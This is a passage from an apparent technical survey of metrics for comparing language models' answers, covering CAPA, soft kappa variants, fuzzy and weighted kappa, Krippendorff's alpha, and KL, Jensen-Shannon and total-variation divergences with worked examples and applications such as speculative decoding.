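It removes the effect of tempting options but not of shared difficulty, because e1 and e2 are averages over the whole benchmark. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure mixes failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer, and that separating the two would make the results clearer.

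On real data the two measures ranked pairs of models in much the same order. Tieman and Markou compared them on the eight benchmarks with fixed options, using each model's most frequent answer to calculate discrete CAPA. Before any adjustment for chance, the rank correlation between the two kinds of agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.96. After adjustment it ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. It rose on every benchmark except Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it fell from 0.94 to 0.87. A tempting option raises CAPA for most pairs at once, so the values can rise while their order stays largely the same. The uniform baseline may therefore be good enough for choosing the least similar pair on one benchmark, but it is riskier when someone interprets the value itself or compares it across benchmarks.

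Another result in the same study suggests that agreement of this kind reflects the models and not only the test. Tieman and Markou collected the 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They counted two models' replies as more different the less one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's, after removing the effect of which characters each used. Pairs with more different replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even with accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.22. Still, if shared errors came only from hard questions and tempting options, there would be little reason for them to vary with how the models write about something else.

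### When every model shares the flaw

A baseline taken from other models also has a serious weakness, because it can hide similarity that all the models share. Suppose all 38 models learned the same false claims from the same web pages, and all models that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. The factor h is then 1. For two models that are each 60% accurate and whose errors fall on unrelated questions, the raw rate is 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25, which equals the expected rate. The corrected value is therefore 0, the same as for two models that never influenced each other and had no training data in common. CAPA, with its fixed baseline, gives 0.18 if there are four options.

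Models may give the same wrong answer because the question was written to mislead or because all their training data contains the same false claim. Both causes produce the same pattern of answers, so no calculation on those answers alone can distinguish them. CAPA counts the agreement as similarity in either case. Correcting for a population baseline discounts it in either case, because the corrected value measures whether a pair is more alike than other pairs in the population. The corrected value therefore doesn't show that these models would accept one another's shared errors.

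Which error is worse depends on the decision. A developer who must choose two of the 38 models can't avoid a flaw they all share, so it makes sense to subtract it and compare what varies between pairs. A developer who wants to know whether any second model would catch the first one's mistakes needs the raw rate. In this example, both models give the same wrong answer in a quarter of the pairings with an error. The population baseline also makes a pair's value depend on which other models are included. Adding ten close relatives of one model could change the result for two models outside that family, whereas CAPA needs only the two models and the answer key.

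### The highest attainable value

Accuracy also limits how far from zero a value can go. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derived an upper limit for error consistency when two accuracies differ by d. One model must be right and the other wrong on at least a share d of the questions, so observed agreement is at most 1 − d. For a given gap, chance agreement is lowest when the accuracies lie equally far above and below 0.5, where it is (1 − d²)/2. Putting both into the formula gives

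error consistency ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

When the two accuracies are centred on 0.5, the limit is 0.80 for a gap of 0.1, 0.45 for a gap of 0.3 and 0.20 for a gap of 0.5. Other pairs have a lower limit, such as the 0.62 given earlier for accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8. The same limits apply to CAPA on two-option questions, with the mean probability each model gives the correct option in place of its accuracy. With four options, the limit for 0.9 and 0.8 rises only to 0.63.

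This can change how published results are interpreted. Qian, Geisler and Wei reanalysed responses to pictures reduced to their outlines, which people recognised well and neural networks recognised badly. They found low consistency where the accuracy gap was large, and concluded that the gap explained part of the low agreement between people and networks reported by Geirhos and colleagues. They also found that part of the networks' similarity to one another in that work came from a shared bias in turning probabilities into answers. The networks chose among broad categories by averaging the probabilities of many narrower ones, which led them to favour the same few categories. When Qian, Geisler and Wei replaced this step with a trained classifier, accuracy rose and the networks' consistency with one another fell.

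One response is to divide the excess by its highest attainable value instead of by 1 − chance agreement, as Safak (2020) proposed for Cohen's kappa in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*. For the earlier models with 90 and 80 right answers, the excess is 0.08 and could be at most 0.16, so the rescaled value is 0.50 instead of 0.31. Cohen objected in 1960 that disagreement forced by the raters' different habits is still disagreement. The same objection applies to oversight, where a weaker judge that disagrees with a stronger model because it knows less is still disagreeing. Goel and colleagues do not rescale positive CAPA values.

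Fixed verbal labels make little sense when the attainable limits differ so much between pairs of models. A widely used scale for kappa calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", and Safak criticises it as arbitrary because it ignores the attainable range. A CAPA of 0.21 could be the maximum for one pair but only a third of the maximum for another.

### The lowest attainable value

The lower end is even more restricted. Two models that each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly can disagree on at most 20% of them, which happens when they never make an error on the same question. Observed agreement is then 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.82, so CAPA is −0.02 / 0.18 = −0.11. This is the lowest score possible at these accuracies, and therefore the best possible result in a search for models that cover each other's mistakes.

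Goel and colleagues suggest rescaling negative values using a method from Safak, which turns this into −0.02 / (0.82 − 0.80) = −1. The denominator must contain the lowest possible agreement, because using the observed agreement would make every negative result −1, however small the shortfall.

Their formula for the lowest possible agreement gives zero whenever the two models' mean correct probabilities add up to less than 1, which is wrong for two-option questions. If each model's mean is 0.4, both must be wrong at least 20% of the time, and they then agree because there is only one wrong option. The minimum is therefore 0.20, and using zero instead would give the most opposed pair possible a score of −0.62. Safak's general result avoids the problem by using the category with the largest chance agreement, here "wrong", which gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.20.

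Even with the right minimum, the rescaled values are hard to average. Suppose every model in two pairs is 90% accurate on 100 two-option questions, so that each pair is expected to agree on 82 by chance. If one pair agrees on 84 questions and the other on 80, the first scores 0.11 and the second scores −1. The mean of −0.44 would suggest strong opposition, even though the pairs' average agreement is exactly the 82 expected by chance. Rescaling also magnifies noise, since a difference of two questions out of 100 can move a score from 0 to −1.

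## Probabilistic versions of Cohen's, Scott's and Fleiss's coefficients

CAPA calculates chance agreement from how often each model is right. Cohen's kappa and its relatives calculate it from how often each rater uses each category, so they need no answer key. Goel and colleagues give versions of these older coefficients that work with probabilities, for comparison with CAPA. These soft kappas use the same observed agreement as CAPA, the average over all questions of Σ p1(o)·p2(o), and the same final formula, and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that the word "chance" can obscure this difference. Nobody observes chance agreement directly, and its value depends on an assumption about how unrelated raters would answer.

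### Four baselines

Let P1(c) be the probability that model 1 gives to class c, averaged over all questions, and let P2(c) be the same average for model 2. On a multiple-choice test, the classes are the option positions (first, second and so on). Soft Cohen's kappa assumes that unrelated models would each follow their own average distribution, P1 or P2. Soft Scott's pi assumes that both would follow one pooled distribution. Bennett's S, a coefficient from 1954, assumes that all classes are equally likely.

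The last two columns apply each baseline to the two-question example, where observed agreement is 0.61.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement (n options) | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Cohen | Σ P1(c)·P2(c) | 0.605 | 0.01 |
| Soft Scott | Σ [(P1(c) + P2(c))/2]² | 0.625 | −0.04 |
| Soft S | 1/n | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| CAPA | p̄1·p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2)/(n − 1) | 0.505 | 0.21 |

On two items, model 1 gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85, and model 2 gives it 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.65. Soft Cohen's chance agreement is therefore 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.605. Soft Scott pools the two models' averages into 0.75 for the first option and 0.25 for the second, so its chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that pooling never lowers chance agreement, so Scott's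 coefficient never exceeds Cohen's.

The ordinary versions, which use top-1 answers, are undefined on this example, although Goel and colleagues report the result as 0. Both models choose the first option twice, so observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

Bennett's S rises when categories that nobody uses are added, a weakness that Scott noticed in 1955. If both questions had two more options to which neither model gave any probability, soft S would rise from 0.22 to 0.48. Soft Cohen and soft Scott would not change. CAPA would rise from 0.21 to 0.38, because it spreads chance agreement evenly over the wrong options, including those that no model would choose.

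Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters, because it pools the averages of all the raters. Goel and colleagues' formula for its observed agreement counts how many models chose each class, so it uses labels and not probabilities. A fully soft version can instead use the average of Σ p1·p2 over all pairs of models, as CAPA does for groups. With the third model from the earlier example, observed agreement is 0.53. The three models' averages for the first option are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45, which pool to 0.65. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and soft Fleiss is −0.03. Keeping the models' averages separate within each pair, as Cohen's kappa does, gives 0.02.

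### The order of the options

Suppose we swap the two options of question 2, so that the correct one comes first on both questions. Each model still gives each answer the same probability as before. Model 1's distributions are now (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and model 2's are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Averaged over the two questions, both models' distributions become (0.55, 0.45).

| | Original order | Correct option first |
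|---|---|---|
| Soft Cohen | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Soft Scott | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Soft S | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CAPA | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The numerator of soft Cohen is the covariance between the two models' probabilities for each class, summed over all classes. In the original order, both models' probabilities for the first option barely change between questions, so their covariance is small. After the swap, they fall from 0.9 to 0.2 for one model and from 0.7 to 0.4 for the other.

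If the correct option is always listed first, "first" and "second" mean "correct" and "incorrect", and soft Cohen's kappa and CAPA have the same chance agreement. On two-option questions, CAPA is therefore soft Cohen's kappa with the answers coded as correct or incorrect.

A similar result holds for questions with more options, as long as every question has the same number. If the correct option is placed first and each question is included once for every possible order of its wrong options, observed agreement stays the same and each model's average probability for every wrong position becomes (1 − p̄)/(n − 1). Soft Cohen then equals CAPA. Merging the wrong options into one class would instead give a soft version of error consistency.

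Real tests usually put the correct answer in a random position, so if the models have no preference for particular positions, all the averages are close to 1/n. Soft Cohen, soft Scott and soft S then give nearly the same value, and none of them adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options, agree on 81.3% of questions. Chance agreement is 25%, so all three coefficients are about 0.75. At 50% accuracy, they are about 0.11. CAPA is 0 in both cases.

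Many models prefer particular positions. *ADAGE* (2026) reports the letters that 14 models chose on 716 analogy questions whose correct answers were spread almost evenly over A to D. Aya Expanse 8B chose B 480 times and A only 7 times. The larger Aya Expanse 32B chose B 345 times and A 45 times. Two models that picked letters at these rates without reading the questions would choose the same letter 43% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa would be 0 because its baseline includes the letter preferences. Their discrete CAPA would be 0.24 because its baseline is about 25% for two models that are right a quarter of the time.

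Letter averages can therefore help show whether similarity comes from a shared habit of choosing certain positions. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) checks for this with a position baseline. The sentences that two models selected overlapped by 62.3%, but position alone accounted for 42.0 points of that. For multiple-choice tests, a simpler check is to shuffle the options and ask the models again.

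### When class averages are meaningful

Class averages are more informative when each class means the same thing on every item, as with sentiment labels or safe/unsafe verdicts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether chatbot responses violated a given rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people who labelled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Here a rater's average shows how readily that rater finds a violation, and two strict raters will often agree just because both are strict.

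The earlier example of two models that approve 90% of cases at random shows the advantage. Discrete CAPA was 0.64, but Cohen's kappa is 0 because its chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 0.82.

The choice of baseline matters most when one class is much more common than the rest. In *CAPRA* (2026), two reviewers assessed the template and tone of ten reports. One passed all ten and the other passed nine. They agreed on 90% of the reports, but Cohen's chance agreement is also 1 × 0.9 = 90%, so kappa is 0. Scott's pi is −0.05 and Bennett's S is 0.80. Gwet's AC1, whose chance agreement falls as one class becomes more dominant, is 0.89.

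Artstein and Poesio defend low values in such cases. When nearly everything belongs to one class, raters can agree often without being able to tell the classes apart, so the test is whether they agree on the rare class, which the two reviewers never did. Menzner and Leidner treat the different baselines as answers to different questions and advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results.

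A milder case appears in *Judging the Judges* (2024), where people marked models' answers as right or wrong. For answers from Llama 2 7B, they agreed 98.3% of the time and Scott's pi was 0.964. For the stronger Llama 3.1 70B, agreement was slightly higher, at 98.7%, but pi was lower, at 0.958. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.54 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. It was probably higher for the second because more of that model's answers were right, which made "right" the dominant class.

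### Separate or pooled averages

*Judging the Judges* recommends Scott's pi over Cohen's kappa for comparing model judges with people. Goel and colleagues disagree for comparisons between models. They argue from the earlier example of two pairs with the same observed agreement. Pooling the accuracies gives both pairs a score of 0, while keeping them separate gives 0.26 to the pair with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8. However, they call the other pair, whose accuracies are both 0.5, the more similar, even though it has the lower score in their own calculation.

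Unlike Scott's baseline, Cohen's discounts some of the disagreement that comes from the raters' different habits. Artstein and Poesio say the choice between them should depend on the purpose. Scott's pi suits testing whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other raters, because every disagreement then counts against the procedure, including disagreement caused by one rater being stricter. But suppose an investor consults an optimistic analyst who usually says "buy" and a pessimistic one who usually says "sell". Their agreement on a particular stock is better evidence than agreement between two optimists, and Cohen's kappa takes this into account.

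By this reasoning, both recommendations can be right. A model judge meant to replace human markers should lose points for being more lenient than they are. A researcher who asks whether two particular models fail together should take their accuracies as given. Artstein and Poesio found that the choice rarely makes much difference for human raters, and that the difference shrinks as the number of raters grows. The choice can matter more for models, whose accuracies may be far apart.

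### The simulation

Goel and colleagues also compared CAPA, error consistency, soft Cohen and soft Scott on 10,000 simulated two-option observations. Model 1 always gives (0.99, 0.01) and is right 90% of the time. In one series, model 2 also prefers the first option, and its probability for that option rises to 0.99. In the other, it increasingly prefers the second option. The formulas give these values at four points:

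| Model 2 always gives | CAPA | Error consistency | Soft Cohen | Soft Scott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | no single top-1 answer | 0 | −0.32 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.96 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that soft Cohen and soft Scott are unsuitable for measuring model similarity, and that error consistency overstates it. CAPA reflects the change in model 2's probabilities, but error consistency does not. Soft Scott comes closest to −1 for opposed models, but it also gives −0.32 when model 2 is only guessing.

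The case against soft Cohen is weaker. Neither model's distribution changes from one question to the next, so the covariance is zero and soft Cohen is 0. If the classes were "safe" and "unsafe", that would be a reasonable result for two models whose outputs don't depend on what they are judging. On a multiple-choice test, the 0 is another instance of the option-order problem, here with the first option correct on 90% of questions. If the correct option came first on every question, soft Cohen would equal CAPA in every row.

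Goel and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean confidence in their simulation. They call model 1 highly calibrated, but it gives 0.99 to answers that are right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.09. If both models always gave (0.9, 0.1), they would be perfectly calibrated and still identical, but CAPA would be only 0.39. CAPA's rise towards 1 in the simulation therefore depends on the models becoming overconfident.

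### Raters who choose several categories

Soft Cohen's formula is at least two decades old. Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004) used it in *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability for multiply labeled data points* to measure agreement on emails that people could label with a main category and an optional second one. They gave the main label a weight between 0.5 and 1 and the second label the rest, then calculated observed and chance agreement exactly as soft Cohen does. Average kappa was 0.299 when they ignored second labels and 0.281 when they weighted both labels equally.

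Like CAPA, their method can give identical answers less than full agreement. If two people both choose "question" first and "answer" second for an email, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on it is only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Reversing one person's order lowers it only to 0.48. Menzner and Leidner object that this penalises people for using several labels even when all the labels are correct.

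Fuzzy kappa avoids the problem by replacing the product with the smaller of the two values:

observed agreement = mean over items of Σ min(p1(c), p2(c))

Identical distributions now have an agreement of 1, because the minimum of two equal probabilities is that same probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) gives the same reason for using the minimum. Agreement is 0.98 between (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49), and 0.52 between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49). The sum of products was about 0.5 for both pairs.

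Researchers first used fuzzy kappa to compare maps, because shifting one of two identical checkerboards by one square drops ordinary kappa from 1 to −1. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) adapted it for people who can assign several categories to the same text or picture. Two people assigned up to four of 20 categories to each of 100 tourist photographs of Peru. Fuzzy kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for ordinary kappa using only the first category.

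Fuzzy kappa computes chance agreement as the average overlap between the two raters' answers when the items are paired at random. In the two-question example, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so fuzzy kappa is 0. When the correct option is listed first, chance agreement falls to 0.65 and fuzzy kappa rises to 0.43. Using the minimum solves the self-agreement problem, but fuzzy kappa still depends on the order of the options.

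### Ordered classes

Some mistakes are worse than others when the classes have an order, such as low, medium and high risk. Weighted kappa gives each pair of classes i and j a penalty w(i, j) that grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − mean[Σ w(i, j)·p1(i)·p2(j)] / Σ w(i, j)·P1(i)·P2(j)

The sums run over all pairs of classes. If every pair of different classes has a penalty of 1, the coefficient is soft Cohen. A common alternative penalty is the distance between the two classes divided by the maximum distance, then squared. With this penalty, if the true class is "high" and a model gives it 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.1 if the other 0.4 is on "medium" and 0.4 if it is on "low".

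The soft version is mainly used in training. Ordinary weighted kappa changes in jumps as top-1 answers change, so gradient descent can't optimise it. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) therefore uses a version that replaces the model's labels with its probabilities. The second "rater" is the answer key, with probability 1 on the correct class. *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) trains models this way so that the loss penalises near misses less than large errors. *Learn2Agree* (2021) replaces the answer key with the labels of several annotators and minimises log(1 − κ) for each annotator.

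A model trained in this way may classify well without giving good probabilities. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) finds the method useful for classification but of limited use for estimating distributions.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two raters' answers to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the pooled data, regardless of item or rater. Researchers can choose the distance, as long as identical answers have a distance of 0. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) accepts user-defined distances, so researchers can use alpha to compare whole answer distributions.

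Soft Scott isn't a special case of alpha with 1 − Σ p1·p2 as the distance, because that quantity isn't 0 for two identical distributions unless they put everything on one option. The sum of the squared differences between the probabilities is always 0 for identical distributions. In the two-question example, this distance is 0.08 on each question, and the average over all pairs of the four distributions is 0.067, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.067 = −0.20. With the correct option first, the expected distance rises to 0.387 and alpha to 0.79, because the distributions vary much more between questions while the distance between the models on each question stays the same.

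Alpha also works for free text. In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) replace exact matching with the estimated probability that two descriptions mean the same thing. They call the results soft Cohen's and soft Fleiss's kappa, and note that soft Fleiss's kappa is essentially alpha with 1 minus that probability as the distance. "Soft" has a different meaning here, since each annotator gives a single answer and only the match between answers is a matter of degree.

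Alpha is hard to interpret because its value for the same data depends on the distance chosen. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) describes a set of translations with an alpha of only 0.35, although translations of the same sentence were clearly more alike than translations of different ones.

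## Divergences between answer distributions

A divergence measures how far apart two answer distributions are, whereas CAPA and the soft kappas start from the chance that random draws from two models match. A divergence is therefore always zero for a model compared with itself, and it needs neither an answer key nor a baseline. Three divergences are in common use, and they can rank pairs of models differently by closeness.

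### Definitions

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each option by its probability under the first model:

KL(p1‖p2) = Σ p1(o) · log2(p1(o) / p2(o))

KL divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It ranges from 0 to infinity and depends on which model comes first. On question 1 of the two-question example, model 1 gives (0.9, 0.1) and model 2 gives (0.7, 0.3). The divergence from model 1 to model 2 is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.3) = 0.168 bits, and the divergence from model 2 to model 1 is 0.222 bits.

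Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p1 + p2)/2:

JS(p1, p2) = ½ KL(p1‖m) + ½ KL(p2‖m)

On question 1 the midpoint is (0.8, 0.2). Model 1 is 0.053 bits from it and model 2 is 0.041 bits from it, so the JS divergence is their average, 0.047 bits. The value is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no option in common. If a coin flip selects one of the two models and only an answer sampled from that model is revealed, the JS divergence is the average number of bits the answer gives about which model produced it.

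Unlike the JS divergence, its square root, called the JS distance, satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The JS divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, but each is only 0.31 from (0.5, 0.5), so the detour totals 0.62. With square roots, the detour is 1.12, longer than the direct distance of 1. The triangle inequality matters when clustering models or placing them on a map.

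Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p1, p2) = ½ Σ |p1(o) − p2(o)|

Total variation (TV) is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. If an observer has to guess which of the two models gave an answer, the best strategy is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time. In the example, TV is 0.20 on both questions, so this strategy is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean |
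|---|---|---|---|
| KL, model 1 to model 2 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| KL, model 2 to model 1 | 0.222 | 0.151 | 0.186 |
| JS divergence | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| JS distance | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Total variation is the same on both questions because the models' probabilities differ by 0.2 on each option. The other measures are higher on question 1, where model 2 gives the less likely option three times the probability that model 1 does, compared with twice the probability on question 2.

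All of these divergences distinguish the two pairs of distributions that the sum of products could not. The JS divergence is 0.0003 between (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49), and 0.27 between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49).

### Probabilities near zero

The measures differ most when one model almost rules out an option that the other allows. Suppose model 1 gives two options probabilities of (0.99, 0.01), and model 2 gives the second option a smaller and smaller probability.

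| Model 2's probability for the second option | KL, model 1 to model 2 | JS divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.185 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The KL divergence in the middle row is higher than the 0.168 on question 1 of the example. By that measure, two models that differ by 0.01 on each option are further apart than two that differ by 0.2. JS divergence and total variation give the opposite order.

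Softmax never produces an exact zero, but zeros are common when researchers estimate a distribution from repeated answers. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) give a model the same prompt many times, do the same with a changed prompt, and compare the two sets of responses. A response that appears in only one set has an estimated probability of zero in the other. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use total variation and JS divergence, which both stay finite in that case.

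Top-1 answers are the extreme case, with a probability of 1 on one option and 0 on the rest. KL divergence is then infinite whenever the answers differ. Mean JS divergence and mean total variation both equal the share of questions on which the two models give different answers.

### Independent and coordinated draws

Total variation is also directly connected to agreement:

Σ min(p1(o), p2(o)) = 1 − TV(p1, p2)

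Fuzzy kappa uses the sum of minimums, Σ min(p1, p2), as its observed agreement. Like Σ p1·p2, it is the probability that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. Σ p1·p2 assumes that the models draw independently, while Σ min(p1, p2) is the highest match probability that coordinating the draws can achieve if each model still follows its own answer distribution.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe the standard procedure for reaching this maximum. On question 1 of the example it works as follows:

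1. Model 1 draws an answer from (0.9, 0.1).
2. Model 2 copies the answer with probability p2/p1, or always if that ratio is above 1. It therefore copies the first option 0.7/0.9 = 78% of the time and the second option every time.
3. If model 2 doesn't copy, it draws from the options to which it gives more probability than model 1 does. Here that leaves only the second option.

Model 2 gives the first option 0.9 × 0.78 = 70% of the time and the second option 30% of the time, in line with its distribution. The two answers match with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.66 for independent draws and 0.6 for draws coordinated to differ as often as possible. The answer distributions alone therefore don't determine how often two models give the same answer.

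The two sums also give different results when a model is compared with itself. Two copies of model 1 on question 1 would match 82% of the time if they drew independently, and two copies of model 2 only 58% of the time. With coordinated draws, any model matches itself every time. The lower figures describe what happens when a developer samples a judge and the model it judges separately, but they are misleading as evidence that the models differ, because two uncertain models will often give different answers even if their distributions are the same.

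### Acceptance rates in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by a large language model, routinely uses coordinated draws. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once. The target model accepts or replaces each token by the procedure above, so the text still follows the target model's distribution. Each token's chance of acceptance is Σ min(p1, p2), a result that *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper by Leviathan and colleagues.

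A simpler scheme would let both models draw tokens independently and keep those that match. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out that this can reject tokens even when the draft and target are the same model. The loss grows over several tokens because the target discards everything after the first rejection. If every position had the distributions of question 1, the target would keep an average of 2.4 tokens from a four-token draft with coordinated draws and 1.6 with independent draws.

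Developers often train draft models to minimise KL divergence or the closely related cross-entropy, although total variation seems the obvious choice. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) compares these objectives and explains why total variation has trouble early in training. Suppose the target gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the draft gives it 0.001. Total variation weights the correction for that token by the draft's probability, so the draft barely learns from it, whereas KL divergence weights the correction by the target's probability. Total variation matched or beat several published objectives when Sharma fine-tuned existing draft models, but adding a small amount of KL divergence helped substantially when training from scratch. In fine-tuning, a loss that moved gradually from a KL-like penalty to total variation raised the average number of accepted tokens by 9.8% over cross-entropy.

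Some methods accept a few extra tokens to run faster, so their output no longer follows the target model's distribution exactly. *AdaSD* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses JS distance to decide which tokens to accept, because KL divergence can grow without limit, which makes a stable threshold hard to set.

### Sharing random numbers

In the standard procedure, model 2 needs access to model 1's distribution. Using the same random numbers can also coordinate two models' answers without any exchange between the models, but the match rate then depends on how the models use those numbers.

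The simplest method draws one number between 0 and 1 for both models. Each model divides that range into consecutive intervals, one per option, and picks the option whose interval contains the number. With the earlier distributions, (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), the models match 60% of the time, which is the maximum. Swapping the first two options in both lists shifts the intervals and lowers the match rate to 20%, below the 29.5% for independent draws. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes the same effect in token sampling, where moving probability between two early tokens shifts the intervals of all later tokens.

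Daliri and colleagues study a method that does not depend on the order of the options. The models share one random number u between 0 and 1 for each option, and each picks the option with the lowest value of −ln(u)/p, where p is its own probability for that option. With two options, the models always pick the same one with the maximum possible probability, 1 − TV, but with more options the probability of agreement can be lower than the maximum. For the three-option pair above, it is 46%, compared with 29.5% for independent draws and a maximum of 60%. On next-token distributions from a large and a small Gemma model, they found that it was often close to the maximum.

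In a group of three or more models, the pairs may not all be able to reach their maximum match rates, Σ min, at the same time, even if the models fully coordinate their draws. Suppose three models each split their probability evenly between two of three options, and each leaves out a different one. Any two of them could match half the time, so the average of Σ min over all pairs is 0.5. But no option is open to all three, so at most one pair can match on any draw. The three match rates therefore can't add up to more than 1, and the highest average the group can achieve is about 0.33.

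Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use shared random numbers to compare models' accuracy with fewer samples. On question 1, model 1 is right with probability 0.9 and model 2 with probability 0.7. With independent draws, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. With shared numbers, model 2 is never right when model 1 is wrong, so the variance falls to 0.16 while the average difference remains 0.2. An evaluator would therefore need about half as many samples for the same precision. On real benchmarks, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by as much as 75%.

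When a judge compares two answers directly, sharing random numbers can also change the result, because the result depends on which answers are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with more than two models, this can change the ranking even with unlimited samples.

### Comparing whole texts

Divergences also apply to whole replies, but there are far too many possible replies to sum over. One can instead estimate the KL divergence from model 1 to model 2 by having model 1 write replies and averaging model 1's log-probability for each reply minus model 2's. Comparing many models this way takes a lot of compute because each model must score the replies of all the others. With 552 models, there are 304,152 ordered pairs.

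Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, avoid this by giving every model the same fixed set of prompts and responses. Each model only computes the log-probability of each response, and the resulting list of numbers represents the model. To compare two models, subtract one list from the other and call the differences d. Then

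KL ≈ ½ · variance of d

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Oyama and colleagues used the lists to draw a map of 552 models, on which models from the same family tend to lie close together.

The approximation works because each model's probabilities sum to 1. The difference d is the log of p1/p2, so e^(−d) is p2/p1, and its average over texts from model 1 is exactly 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2. For this to average 1, the mean of d must be about half the mean of d². The mean of d is the KL divergence, and the mean of d² is close to the variance of d because the mean of d is small, so the KL divergence is about half the variance.

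In Question 2 of the example, d is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for the first option and ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for the second. If the fixed answers come from the midpoint of the two distributions, (0.7, 0.3), half the variance of d is 0.101 nats, which is a good estimate of the average of the two KL divergences, 0.098 nats. But if 99% of the fixed answers are the first option, the estimate falls to 0.005 nats, because nearly all the answers have the same d. The fixed texts must therefore resemble what the models would write, and Oyama and colleagues state this as a condition of the method.

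The rank correlation between the approximation's estimates and those from the direct method, in which models write their own replies, was 0.94 for eight models and 10,000 prompts, and 0.83 for 24 models and 1,000 prompts. The approximation is good enough to find a model's near neighbours, but less reliable for ordering pairs of models that are about equally far apart.

The variance also ignores any constant difference. If one model's log-probability for every response in the set is five nats lower than another's, the variance is zero and the two models appear identical. The published maps avoid this by keeping each model's average log-probability, so their distances reflect the average difference as well as the variance.

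### How much the choice of divergence matters

KL and JS divergence can rank pairs differently in constructed examples, but evidence from real distributions suggests that this is uncommon. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, sorted a benchmark's questions into topics by how similarly a model treats them. They measured this similarity with a symmetric form of KL divergence between the model's token distributions on each pair of questions. For one model, OLMo 2 7B, they repeated the calculation with JS divergence, and again with KL divergence restricted to the 50 most likely tokens of each distribution.

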